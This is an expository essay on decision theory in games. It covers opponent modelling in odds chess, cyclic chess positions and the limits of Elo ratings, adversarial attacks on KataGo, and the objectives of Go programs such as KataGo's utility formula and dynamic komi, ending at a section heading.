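In *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, Mariotti (1995) raised a more fundamental objection. He argued that even two relatively uncontroversial axioms of Savage's theory of choice, ordering and dominance, conflict with elementary principles of game theory. Ordering combines completeness and transitivity. Dominance means roughly that if one option does at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, the player should like it at least as much. Mariotti traced the conflict to the way decision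 theory separates a person's acts from states of nature. This is close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's objection that other people, unlike the weather, are reasoning too.

In odds chess, this means Ann can't always treat Ben's 30% chance of finding the hard reply as fixed. If he knows that she sets traps, he may spend longer on every check and find the reply 60% of the time. Her chance of winning with the trap then falls from 70% to 40%. That is still much better than the quiet move's 2%, and the trap would remain better until he found the hard reply 98% of the time. So Mariotti's objection makes her probabilities less reliable but doesn't change her decision here. It would matter more if her two moves had similar chances of winning, or if Ben kept adjusting to her adjustments.

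Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, also doubts that a player can treat uncertainty about an opponent's strategy as ordinary missing information. He argues that every game with imperfect information violates an essential condition of Bayesian rationality. Even if he is right, Ann still has to choose between moves that have the same minimax value, and a rough estimate of Ben's mistakes is more useful to her than none.

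### The cost of a wrong opponent model

In a lost position, minimax guarantees Ann nothing, so a wrong model of her opponent can't leave her worse off than that guarantee. It can still lead her to choose the worse of two bad moves. If she mistakes a club player for a random mover, she plays the quiet move and loses 68 percentage points of winning chances, whereas with the opposite mistake she sets the trap and loses only 10. She should therefore lean towards assuming a competent opponent when she is unsure.

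The risk is greater once Ben has made a mistake. Suppose Ann can now force a draw, which she values at 0.5, or set a new trap that wins if he misses one reply and loses if he finds it. She should set the trap if she thinks he is less than 50% likely to find the reply. If she puts his chance at 30% and it is really 80%, she gives up a certain 0.5 for an expected 0.2.

In Joshi's experiments with normal chess, two copies of Leela searched each other's replies normally only up to a set limit. A low limit made each copy model its opponent as weaker than it was. The copies played 100 games at each of several limits. With an extremely high limit, most games were draws, but with a limit of one visit, there were more than 2.5 decisive games for every draw. Joshi attributes the change to moves that work against weak opponents but are objectively bad. The decisive games were useful for training, but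 the standard of play was lower.

Gundawar and colleagues tested a safeguard against this problem. Before playing a move, their program compares it with the main engine's choice and plays the engine's choice instead if the engine rates it higher. Against Stockfish at five seconds, this improved the score from 10–10 to 10½–9½, a difference too small to mean much. They thought the safeguard was useful against very strong opponents, who can punish small errors, but might slightly reduce the score against weak ones. It would be of little use at the start to a player giving knight odds to a human, because the engine's own choice is presumably losing too.

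Leela can also overestimate its opponents. According to the report on the Jerusalem tournament, it plays as if the human is strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. When its opponent comes out of the opening in good shape, Leela is therefore often willing to repeat moves and settle for half a point. Weaker humans take the offer, and stronger ones keep trying to win. Leela's performance rating was 2417 against titled players but 2321 overall, a pattern that is normal for the odds versions, according to the report. A better estimate of each opponent's skill could have helped Leela decide when to play on, without changing how much it valued a draw.

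A human can study Leela's habits too. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a post on Lichess, describes one player's attempt to beat the knight-odds version with a 250-year-old gambit line. According to the post, Leela doesn't avoid ordinary opening theory at knight odds, which works well for it when the position can stay closed. An opponent who knows this can prepare openings that don't stay closed and keep trying them until one works.

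## Chess positions that beat one another in a cycle

In odds chess, Ann's best move depends on how Ben is likely to reply. The combined worth of her pieces can similarly depend on Ben's pieces. *Intransitively Winning Chess Players' Positions* (Poddiakov, 2022) gives an example with four set-ups, each a placement of only one side's pieces. Set-ups A and C are for White, and B and D are for Black. White always moves first. When A and B share a board, A wins. In the same way, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A.

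Poddiakov's cycle has four set-ups because each belongs to either White or Black, and every game needs one White set-up and one Black set-up. A cycle of three is possible if either colour can use any set-up.

### Rock, paper and scissors on a chessboard

*Rock, Paper, Scissors* (2013), a post on Dana Mackenzie's blog, gives a cycle of three positions. The table shows where White places the pieces. Black uses the mirror-image squares, so Black's Paper has its king on g7 and its bishops on b4 and g4.

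| Set-up | Pieces | Material count | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | King f2, pawns d6 and e6 | 2 | Scissors |
| Scissors | King a7, rook c4, pawn h2 | 6 | Paper |
| Paper | King g2, bishops b5 and g5 | 6 | Rock |

The winner in each pairing wins even if the opponent moves first:

- Paper's bishops attack both of Rock's pawns. If Rock's owner pushes one pawn, a bishop steps in front of the other and holds up both. The bishops then capture the pawns, and two bishops against a bare king is an easy win.
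- Scissors' rook attacks both of Paper's bishops at once, and Paper has no check that would save them. The rook takes a bishop, which leaves a rook and pawn against the other bishop. This is a win, but only if the pawn doesn't advance too fast.
- Rock's pawns are two steps from becoming queens, and Scissors' rook can't stop both. It could take one pawn, let the other become a queen and try to hold out. The post's author couldn't analyse every version of this defence by hand, but a tablebase confirmed that Rock wins.

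The usual piece values get only one of these results right. They correctly favour Paper over Rock, but they rate Scissors and Paper as equal and make Scissors a heavy favourite against Rock. No other values would work either. Suppose that a function $f$ gives each set-up a number without looking at the other side's pieces, and that the higher number always wins. Then

$$f(\text{Rock}) > f(\text{Scissors}) > f(\text{Paper}) > f(\text{Rock}),$$

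which is impossible.

### Poddiakov's claim

Poddiakov uses the same argument to conclude that chess set-ups can't all have "perfect values", meaning fixed numbers that don't depend on the other side's pieces. A single cycle is enough to prove this. Alexander Filatov built one in which each side has only a king and a pawn, and showed that the number of cycles is astronomically large. Nobody knows what share of all set-ups are part of a cycle. Poddiakov suggests estimating it by generating small set-ups at random and looking up the results in tablebases.

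This is a problem for the rule of always choosing the better position. If "better" were transitive, a player could rank all the set-ups once and take the highest one available, but a cycle has no highest one. Poddiakov therefore wants to supplement the theorem that chess has a perfect-play value by distinguishing games where a player can rely on a fixed ranking of each side's set-ups from games where she can't, including chess and checkers.

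He doesn't dispute the theorem itself, which is about whole positions with both sides' pieces on the board. The perfect-play values of these positions still have a transitive order.

For a game in which the ranking does work, Poddiakov uses The Magicians, which he designed to study children's thinking. Two rows of cards show good and bad magicians. A player swaps a card from one row with a card from the other, and a magician who lands between two of the opposite kind changes sides. For a row of three, with X for a good magician and O for a bad one, Poddiakov ranks the arrangements from the good side's point of view as

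$$OOO < OXO < XOO < XXO < XOX < XXX.$$

XOX is better than XXO because the two good magicians can convert a bad one who lands between them.

This game isn't a very convincing contrast with chess. Poddiakov acknowledges in the Russian version, *Нетранзитивные по выигрышности позиции белых и черных в шахматах* (2022), that the board has no empty cells, so anyone who knows where the good magicians are also knows where the bad ones are. A rating of the good side's cards therefore implicitly takes the other side into account. In chess, you can infer very little about where Black's pieces are from where White's are.

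Poddiakov thinks the cycles hardly matter for practical play. He built his set-ups specially and didn't check whether they could arise in a real game. Engine developers already know that they have to consider both sides' pieces, and he offers the cycle as a short theoretical reason for doing so.

### Whether preferences run in a circle

The Russian version also calls the result a local uprising, though not a revolution, against the axiom that preferences are transitive. This would be a serious objection to using utility in chess, since the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires transitivity. Suppose a player who wants to win can choose which side of a board to take. She takes Rock against Scissors, Scissors against Paper, and Paper against Rock. Her preferences seem to form a cycle, which no utility function could represent.

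But these choices aren't between set-ups alone. If she takes Rock on the first board, she plays Rock against Scissors, and if she takes Paper on the last board, she plays Paper against Rock. The three boards offer her six options:

| Board | She takes | Result | She could have taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock and Scissors | Rock | Win | Scissors | Loss |
| Scissors and Paper | Scissors | Win | Paper | Loss |
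| Paper and Rock | Paper | Win | Rock | Loss |

If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, three of the options have utility 1 and three have utility 0, so preferences among them don't form a cycle. "Having Scissors" wins on one board and loses on another, so by Savage's standard it isn't a proper outcome, for the same reason that "I have a racquet" wasn't one for the shopper.

"Beats" is a relation between a set-up and the one it faces. A preference ranks one player's options, given what she believes about her opponent. To see the difference, suppose that two players choose set-ups in secret and then toss a coin for the first move. The winning set-up in each pairing wins whoever moves first, and two identical set-ups give each player an even chance. If the opponent chooses Rock, Scissors and Paper with probabilities $r$, $s$ and $p$, then Rock wins with probability

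$$\tfrac12 r + s = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(s-p),$$

because $r = 1 - s - p$. By the same reasoning, Scissors wins with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p-r)$ and Paper with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(r-s)$.

| Opponent's probabilities (Rock, Scissors, Paper) | Rock wins | Scissors wins | Paper wins | Her order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | Paper, Rock, Scissors |
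| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 | Rock, Scissors, Paper |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.5 | Scissors, Paper, Rock |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Indifferent |

The order in each row is transitive because it comes from comparing three numbers. It changes from row to row because the opponent changes. In the first row, the player prefers Paper to Rock and Rock to Scissors. She also prefers Paper to Scissors, even though Scissors would beat Paper.

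Part of the objection still holds. No single number gives the utility of having Rock against every opponent and every choice he might make. That utility depends on $s$ and $p$, so she needs an opponent model to calculate it. The game as a whole does have a value that doesn't depend on the opponent. If she chooses each set-up a third of the time, she wins half the games whatever he does.

It also matters who chooses first. If the first player's choice is visible, the second player always wins by picking the position that beats it. An instruction to take the better position is therefore enough for the second player, but it doesn't help the first, because every position loses to another.

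Poddiakov also makes an argument about the distances between set-ups on a scale of strength. Each set-up in a cycle beats one neighbour and loses to another, so he thinks the distance between them should be zero. But each also beats the next, so the distance shouldn't be zero. The set-ups are equally strong against an opponent who picks at random, as in the last row of the table, but not against an opponent whose set-up is known. The contradiction therefore rules out only a scale meant to measure strength against both kinds of opponent.

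### What one rating assumes

Players have to bring their habits to a game much as these players bring their set-ups, often without knowing what they will face. Their results can form a cycle too, but the Elo system gives each player a single number. If Ann's and Ben's ratings are $R_A$ and $R_B$, her predicted score against him is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, and these differences add up. If draws are impossible, this means that odds multiply. If Ann beats Ben three times for every loss, and Ben does the same to Carla, then Ann should beat Carla nine times for every loss, or 90% of the time. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, point out that Elo implicitly assumes that strength is additive in this way, which is a stronger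 assumption than transitivity.

Elo can't represent a cycle. If one player always plays Rock, another always plays Scissors and a third always plays Paper, and they all meet equally often, they get the same rating. Elo then predicts an even chance in games whose results are certain.

Adding similar players makes this worse, because a rating partly depends on who else is in the pool. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) calls agents that perform alike "clones" and shows that Elo's prediction error can rise quickly as they are added. Suppose a second Scissors player joins the other three. Rock now has two opponents it always beats, so its rating rises, while Paper's falls. Ratings fitted to a full round of games would give Rock a 74% chance against Paper. With ten Scissors players, the figure would be about 99%, even though Paper still beats Rock every time.

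Bertrand and colleagues also prove that Elo fails on some elementary games without cycles. For example, suppose that Ann beats both Ben and Carla 60% of the time, and Ben beats Carla 95% of the time. If each pair plays equally often, Ann wins 60% of her games and Ben wins 67.5% of his, so Elo ranks Ben above Ann and wrongly predicts that he will usually beat her. Bertrand and colleagues propose a different rating system for such games, which predicted the results of real games significantly better than Elo.

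The same example shows that a measure of a player's worth that ignores the opponent can fail even without a cycle, because transitive results don't guarantee that one player is the best choice against everybody. A team captain who needs someone to play Carla should send Ben, who beats her 95% of the time, even though Ann usually beats Ben.

### Cycles in real games

How much this matters in practice depends on how common cycles are. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues suggest in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that the strategies in games such as noughts and crosses, Go and StarCraft II form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of about the same strength. The top is widest somewhere in the middle and narrows towards the best play, intuitively because there are many more ways to play at a mediocre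 level than to play almost perfectly.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a wide class of games has this spinning-top shape, using the fact that the games unfold over time. They also tested nine real games with a method called Nash clustering. It finds an equilibrium mixture of a collection of strategies, groups the strategies in that mixture into one cluster, then removes them and repeats the process with the rest. Rock, Scissors and Paper would form a cluster of three. If every strategy beat all the weaker ones, each cluster would contain only one strategy, so larger clusters indicate more cycling. The nine games showed the spinning-top shape.

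Cycles also affect how programs should train, because a program that only learns to beat its own latest version could go from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock, winning each time without improving. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore argue that training needs a population of varied strategies, and that the size needed depends on the structure of the game.

Human games also provide evidence of cycles. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) draws on more than a billion games from the chess servers Lichess and FICS. It reports a strong connection between cycling and progress, with players tending to get stuck at ratings where cycling is common and to improve more easily where it is rare. *JiangJun* (2023) used over 10,000 games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online site and found the most cycling at middle ratings, as the spinning-top picture predicts.

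These studies are good evidence that cycles occur outside specially built positions. The link with progress is less certain, because it is a correlation. Players might stop improving at those ratings because each new idea that helps against some opponents hurts against others, or because they have no more time to study. The spinning top mainly describes cycles between strategies of similar strength. When a club player meets a grandmaster, the difference in skill usually decides the result, which helps explain why Elo is so useful despite its assumptions.

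If chess is a draw with best play, nobody can beat a perfect player, so perfect players can't belong to a cycle of this kind. But two perfect players might still get very different results against Ben. One could choose the drawing moves that people find hardest to answer and win most of her games, while the other chose the simplest drawing moves and let him draw. They would draw against each other, but a captain would still have a good reason to prefer the first.

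### Beating KataGo with bad Go

KataGo is one of the strongest Go programs and far better than any human under normal conditions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs specifically to beat it. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They won by getting KataGo to make serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

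The adversaries are not good at Go in general, so a decent amateur could presumably beat them. The amateur would lose to KataGo, which loses to the adversaries, so the three form a cycle of very lopsided matchups. If the amateur beat an adversary 90% of the time, the amateur's odds would be 9 to 1. The adversary's odds against KataGo are about 32 to 1, so Elo's multiplication rule would make the amateur a favourite against KataGo at roughly 290 to 1.

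A cycle like this is very different from the cycles among near equals in the spinning top model. Surveys of ordinary players would probably miss it, because nobody plays like the adversaries without a reason. Wang and colleagues found the adversaries by searching for strategies that beat one particular opponent. So even if a survey shows that cycles are rare among typical strong players, a deliberate search might still find a strong player's weaknesses.

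Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and could then consistently beat superhuman programs. They didn't have to become better at Go in general. A person can therefore change places in the cycle by changing strategy. An expert who wants to win should use the attack against KataGo but play normally against another expert, even though a win is worth 1 and a loss 0 in both games.

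The adversaries also beat other superhuman Go programs that they had not trained against, so the weakness isn't peculiar to KataGo. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained on games against its attackers to defend against them. A program that has learned to beat one adversary can still lose to another that exploits the same kind of mistake, so its record against earlier attacks is weak evidence of how it would do against one designed after its training ended.

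## What Go programs maximise

KataGo lost to its adversaries because it misevaluated certain positions, so those defeats are poor evidence about its objective. Most strong Go programs maximise only their chance of winning, but KataGo's objective also rewards winning by more points.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. At the end, each player gets a point for every intersection she occupies or surrounds. White also gets extra points, called komi, because Black moves first. Komi is typically 7.5, and the half point rules out ties. The player with more points wins, and a win by half a point normally counts the same as a win by fifty.

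### Winning by half a point

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning. Suppose one move gives a 99% chance of winning by half a point, and another gives a 95% chance of winning by 20 points. If a win has a utility of 1 and a loss has a utility of 0, the moves have expected utilities of 0.99 and 0.95, so a program with this objective plays the first move. It would do the same if the second move's winning margin were 100 points.

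When AlphaGo was far ahead, several moves could have practically the same chance of winning, and its objective did not favour the one that kept the most points. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, cite two late moves in one game as examples. As with the chess player who plays aimlessly in a won endgame, giving up points this way does not reduce the chance of winning if the estimates are accurate.

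Earlier Go programs had much less accurate estimates. They judged a position by finishing the game many times with partly random moves and counting the wins. In *MCTS with Information Sharing*, a thesis about the Go program Pachi, Baudiš (2011) explains that this works badly when one side is far ahead, because differences between moves become hard to detect among the random results.

To see why, suppose that a lead of $x$ points gives a winning chance of

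$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/5}} .$$

In an even position, a move that gains 3 points raises the chance of winning from 50% to 65%. With a 20-point lead, the same gain raises it from 98.2% to 99.0%. If the program simulates the game 1,000 times with the move and 1,000 times without it, the first difference is nearly seven times its standard error and the second about one and a half times. The program would need about 19 times as many simulations to detect the second difference as reliably as the first.

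A program with a large lead therefore tends to make moves that achieve almost nothing. It may also start a dangerous fight, because nearly all its simulations end in wins anyway. A strong human would defend her remaining weak spots and avoid complications. When the program is far behind, it tends to pick whichever move its simulations misjudge most, and its opponent can often refute that move easily. Baudiš contrasts this with strong humans giving a handicap, who tend to play patiently and catch up as their opponents make mistakes.

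Playing wildly when behind can be rational. If every quiet move loses by 5 points, a player who only wants to win should prefer a move that loses by 50 points nine times out of ten and wins the tenth time. But in these programs' simulations, such moves often won only because the simulated opponent played badly.

### Moving the komi

Dynamic komi makes the game look closer than it is. During its search, the program replaces the real komi with an imaginary one that gives the opponent extra points when the program is ahead and gives the program extra points when it is behind. In the example above, an imaginary penalty of 20 points would bring the program back to the part of the curve where a 3-point gain is easy to see. The official komi and the final score don't change.

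Baudiš tested several ways of choosing the imaginary komi. The simplest is for handicap games, in which the weaker player, Black, starts with extra stones on the board. If Pachi is Black, with $N$ handicap stones, its imaginary penalty at move $m$ is

$$K = hN\left(1-\frac{m}{M}\right),$$

until move $M$, when it reaches zero. The best values were about 7 for $h$ and 200 for $M$. With six stones, the penalty is 42 points at the start and 21 at move 100. A handicap stone is really worth about 14 points, so this only partly evens out the game.

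Another method works in any game and adjusts $K$ during the search. If $w$ is Pachi's estimated chance of winning with the imaginary komi, then

$$K \leftarrow \begin{cases} K-1 & \text{if } w < 0.45,\\ K+1 & \text{if } w > 0.50 \text{ and } K < R,\\ K & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The limit $R$ starts at infinity. If $w$ falls below 0.45 while $K$ is positive, Pachi sets $R$ to the current $K$ and never gives its opponent that many imaginary points again. Without this limit, $K$ could jump back and forth late in the game, when one point can decide the result. Baudiš also stopped Pachi from giving itself more than 30 points, or any in the last 5% of the game, so that it would resign lost games.

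This method keeps the estimated winning chance roughly constant, so that estimate no longer shows who is ahead. The imaginary komi shows this instead, by giving a bound on the likely margin.

In even games against ordinary Pachi, the version with this method won 54% with 3.6 minutes per game and 59% with 20 minutes. Against GNU Go, it won 29.0%, compared with 27.3% for ordinary Pachi, a difference within the margin of error. A third method, which moved the komi towards the average simulated score, won only 46% against ordinary Pachi. The gains were clearer in handicap games. The method based on winning chances helped Pachi both when it received stones and when it gave them, while the simple formula helped only when it received them.

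Some programmers had been sceptical of dynamic komi because it deliberately puts wrong numbers into the search. The search also averages estimates made with different komi in the same tree. Baudiš found that this did little harm, so a search can apparently tolerate changes to its evaluation while it is running.

### Putting points into the objective

A more direct remedy would be to maximise the expected margin. Pasqualini and colleagues tried this with Leela Zero Score, a program that learned to predict the final score instead of the winner on a 9-by-9 board. They were testing a common belief among programmers that such training doesn't work.

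It worked only partly. The program learned to play sensibly, but it lost 14–1 to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors. Its only win came in one of the five games where it searched 20,000 positions per move instead of 400. It often had a clear advantage, but in balanced positions it sometimes lost by playing too aggressively for a larger margin. It scored 48% against a version of the program SAI rated about 3000, and 15.5% against one rated about 3500.

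Leela Zero Score also stopped improving early in its training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. A different training procedure might have produced a stronger player with the same objective. But one would expect a program that maximises the margin to lose balanced games in pursuit of extra points.

SAI kept the win/loss objective in training but learned how the chance of winning would change with the komi. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes the curve, which has two parameters. If a player receives $k$ extra points, it can be written as

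$$P(\text{win with } k \text{ extra points}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha+k)}},$$

where $\alpha$ is roughly the expected lead and $\beta$ measures how much each point matters. The program learns both numbers from wins and losses, partly by replaying positions with an adjusted komi.

Two positions with the same winning chance can have very different curves, but AlphaGo gives both the same single number. The player wins 98% of the time if $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and also if $\alpha = 40$ and $\beta = 0.1$. But if she gives up 6 points, her chance falls to 73% in the first position and only to 97% in the second.

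SAI has two settings, $\lambda$ and $\mu$, that control how much it plays for points. When both are 0, it maximises its ordinary chance of winning. When both are 1, it judges moves as if the game were always close to even. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, report that with both at 1 it could still win, even against an equally strong copy of itself, but made some suboptimal moves. They suggest a program that plays to recover points while losing and switches to playing for the win once its opponent makes a mistake.

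On a 9-by-9 board, SAI played Black against the 7-dan player Oh Chimin with a 6-point penalty, which made the komi 13.5. At one point in the game, its estimated chance of winning rose from 33.8% to 64.7%. Morandin and colleagues consider it superhuman to beat a professional-level player at this handicap.

### KataGo's utility function

KataGo's objective combines winning with a limited reward for points. It resembles an older device in which 90% of a simulated game's value came from who won and 10% from an S-shaped function of the margin. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the formula. If $x$ is the final margin, positive for a win, then

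$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right).$$

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second lies between $-c$ and $c$. Wu set $c$ to 0.5 for the first two days of training and then to 0.4. The width of the board is $b$, and $x_0$ is the margin KataGo predicts when it starts searching for a move. The arctangent curve is steepest at $x_0$, so an extra point changes the utility most near the predicted margin and very little far from it.

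Suppose that KataGo expects to win by 10 points on a full-sized board and has three possible moves:

- A quiet move wins by 1 point 98% of the time and loses by 5 otherwise.
- An active move wins by 15 points 97% of the time and loses by 5 otherwise.
- A wild move wins by 50 points 60% of the time and loses by 5 otherwise.

The table compares three objectives, with $c = 0.4$ for KataGo's objective. In practice, KataGo approximates the distribution of margins with a bell curve, but the example applies the formula directly.

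| Move | Chance of winning | Average margin | KataGo's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | **98%** | 0.9 | 0.846 |
| Active | 97% | 14.4 | **0.998** |
| Wild | 60% | **28.0** | 0.304 |

A program that maximises its chance of winning plays the quiet move, and one that maximises the average margin plays the wild one. KataGo's formula favours the active move, and would until that move's chance of winning fell to about 90%. A program using the formula would therefore give up almost 8 percentage points of winning chance in this position for a win that is 14 points larger. But every win has a higher utility than every loss, because the second term is too small to reverse that order.

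Wu doesn't report how much this added term changes KataGo's strength. He did test a related feature, training the network to predict the final score and the owner of each intersection. In a shorter training run, removing these predictions lowered the network's rating from 1329 to 1139. With them, the network reached the lower rating with only about 60% as much training. The predictions help even a program that maximises only its chance of winning. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, a map of who owned each intersection at the end shows where the mistake was, while the result alone doesn't.

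### A different goal or a better search

One test of whether such a change alters the goal is whether it would still affect play if the program could calculate perfectly. A perfect player who only wanted to win would not need dynamic komi. Baudiš judged his methods by how many real games the program won with them, so for him they were aids to the search.

Imaginary penalties change what the search maximises while they are in use. With a penalty of 10 points, Pachi maximises its chance of winning by more than 10. If it hasn't lowered the penalty in time, it could reject a certain win by 5 points for a 60% chance of winning by 15. That would be a mistake by its designer's standard, just as a chess program can make a mistake by relying on a poor evaluation score.

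KataGo's added term changes the program's goal, because it makes some wins better than others and so would matter even to a perfect player. Wu, KataGo's developer, included it to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games. *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, a forum thread in which Wu discusses KataGo's score estimates, uses "utility" to mean what KataGo aims to maximise.

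But it isn't one fixed utility function over final margins, because $x_0$ changes with every search. Suppose KataGo can choose between a certain win by 20 points and an even chance of winning by 10 or by 32. If it had estimated a 10-point win, the arctangent terms are 0.31 for the certain win and 0.27 for the gamble, before multiplying by $c$, so it takes the certain win. If it had estimated a 40-point win, which has just turned out to be too high, the terms are −0.52 and −0.45, so it takes the gamble, although the possible results are the same.

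No single function of the margin can represent both choices. Either KataGo has a new utility function for each search, or the outcome has to include the margin it predicted beforehand, as in "won by 20 after predicting 40". That is a strange way to define an outcome for a program, but people often judge results against what they expected.

### Habit and search in AlphaGo

Even if a program has a clear objective, it may not choose every move by comparing consequences. AlphaGo combined three components:

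- A value network estimated the chance of winning from a position.
- A policy network, trained on games between human experts, predicted which move an expert would play.
- A search looked ahead, and finished some games quickly with a simpler move predictor that matched the experts' moves 24% of the time.

The policy network told the search where to look. Wu gives KataGo's version of the rule. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

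$$V + 1.1\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N},$$

where $V$ is the average utility found after that move so far, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tries for all moves. Suppose one move has $V = 0.20$, $P = 0.5$ and 80 tries, while another has $V = 0.15$, $P = 0.3$ and 20 tries. Their totals are about 0.27 and 0.31, so the search tries the second move next although the first looks better.

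AlphaGo's designers published a comparison of versions with different components removed. Versions with the policy network were much stronger than similar versions that used a simpler predictor to guide the search. In 2023, a forum user argued that this result is puzzling if AlphaGo is a maximiser. The value network and search estimate the consequences of moves, but the policy network only recognises what players normally do. If comparing consequences is the best way to choose a move, why does adding the policy network make the program so much stronger?

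One possible explanation is that the value network has systematic errors that the policy network corrects. For example, the value network might overrate moves that disguise a lost position, and a program that maximised the network's estimates would keep choosing those moves. Another possibility is that comparing consequences works badly against an opponent for some deeper reason.

The replies favoured a simpler explanation. An empty board has 361 possible moves, and running the value network on every one of them at every step would use up the available time. One reply used an example from AlphaGo's paper in which the policy network gave the move that turned out best a probability of about 35%, over 120 times what it would be if all 361 moves were equally likely. Someone also pointed out that the moves most worth examining aren't always those with the highest estimated chance of winning. A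 sacrifice that usually fails may occasionally win the game, so it can be worth examining even when its first estimate is poor.

Later programs train their policy networks more directly to guide the search. AlphaGo's policy network learned from human moves, whereas KataGo's learns to predict how often a full search will try each move. In both programs, the policy network guides the search, but the search can still select a different move from the one the network rated highest.

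This explanation seems right and fits the earlier distinction between choosing the correct move and using a sound procedure to find one. But habit still affects the final choice if it keeps the search away from the best move, as happened in Plaskett's Puzzle, where Lc0 devoted nearly all its search to the wrong move. Playing the policy network's top-ranked move without any search would be acting on habit alone.

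### When the description is empty

A more general objection is that anything can count as a utility maximiser. Take any program whose behaviour is fixed, so that after each history $h$ it makes some particular move. Define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the program would make move } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a utility function gives a Go program 1 at each turn for playing the move it would in fact play, and 0 from then on if it ever plays a different one. The program gets 1 at every turn, which is the most it could get, so it maximises this function. The utility has to stay at 0 after a different move because the program might otherwise gain by deviating once to make the game last longer. A Go program that always plays on the first empty intersection maximises a function of this kind, and so does a robot that only twitches. If "AlphaGo maximises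 utility" means only that some such function exists, we learn nothing about AlphaGo from the claim.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't prevent this. Without chance events, they require little more than transitive preferences, and one can always construct a transitive order by ranking the history the program produces first. The objection is that one can't infer a goal from the fact that a utility function fits the behaviour. This is compatible with people building programs that have goals.

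According to one reply, the mathematics is correct but the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the claim. The theory assumes that an agent is pursuing a goal and then shows that expected utility is the right model for it. It was never meant to prove that every agent has a goal. Even according to this reply, the model is not very informative without further restrictions, and the usual theorems aren't enough for studying how agents pursue goals.

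This fits Go programs well. Wu published the formula that KataGo's search is designed to maximise, so we don't have to infer the program's objective from its moves. Even the person who raised the emptiness objection expects a program with an explicit utility function to behave most of the time as if it has a goal, because a function short enough to write down is usually fairly simple. By contrast, the function $U$ above is usually as complicated as the behaviour it describes.

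Another suggestion is to let utility depend only on the state of the world and not on the actions that led to it. In Go, that could mean using only the final score. This rules out many artificial functions, but it still allows a function that gives every final score the same utility, which every program maximises. The definition also has to require that some results have higher utility than others.

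Training is another reason to expect goals of this kind. If training rewards a program for how games end, behaviour that ignores the result will tend to disappear. But the trained program could still have habits that don't help it win. A utility function fitted to all its moves, including its mistakes, would probably not be "win every game".

### Whether non-maximisers must lose

Coherence theorems offer a different defence of expected utility. They aim to show that an agent who can't be described as maximising it will lose something by its own standards. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* begins with a person who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She starts with mushroom, pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for onion and back to mushroom for free. She ends up with the pizza she started with and one penny less.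 Her strategy is dominated, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

The argument also applies to exchange rates. Suppose a Go program values both winning and points. In one position, it gives up 10 points of expected margin to raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. Later, it gives up one percentage point of that chance to gain 5 points of expected margin. If it had made neither exchange, it would have had the same chance of winning and an expected margin 5 points higher. A program with a consistent rate of exchange wouldn't have made both choices. According to Arbital, though, perfect consistency usually requires too much computation.

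Critics argued that no existing theorem proves the general claim. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states that claim precisely, as the conjecture that every strategy in a game either maximises expected utility for some probabilities and utilities or is dominated. It then gives a counterexample in which you can either refuse to play and get nothing, or choose a whole number. If your number matches a hidden one, you lose, and otherwise you win a prize.

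Refusing isn't dominated, because any number you choose might be the hidden one. But refusing can't maximise expected utility either. Let the prize be worth $a$ and the loss cost $b$. There are infinitely many numbers, so their probabilities can't all be large, and at least one number $n$ must have

$$P(n) < \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Choosing that number has an expected utility of $a(1-P(n)) - bP(n)$, which is greater than zero. So a strategy can fail to maximise expected utility without being dominated.

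A reader objected that someone who refuses such a favourable bet is still passing up a gain. The post's author replied that calling the bet "favourable" already assumes probabilities, which the theorem was supposed to justify. According to the post, the conjecture holds for games in which only the first action matters, but it remains open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length. Go has a fixed maximum length if its rules forbid repeated positions and end the game after two passes.

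Even a theorem that covered Go would be weak evidence that a program plays well. A strategy is dominated only if some alternative does at least as well against every possible opponent. A strategy with a terrible opening move might therefore be undominated because it beats one odd opponent who answers every other opening perfectly. It could then maximise expected utility for someone who was sure of meeting that opponent, and still lose to everybody else.

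### Predicting a program's moves

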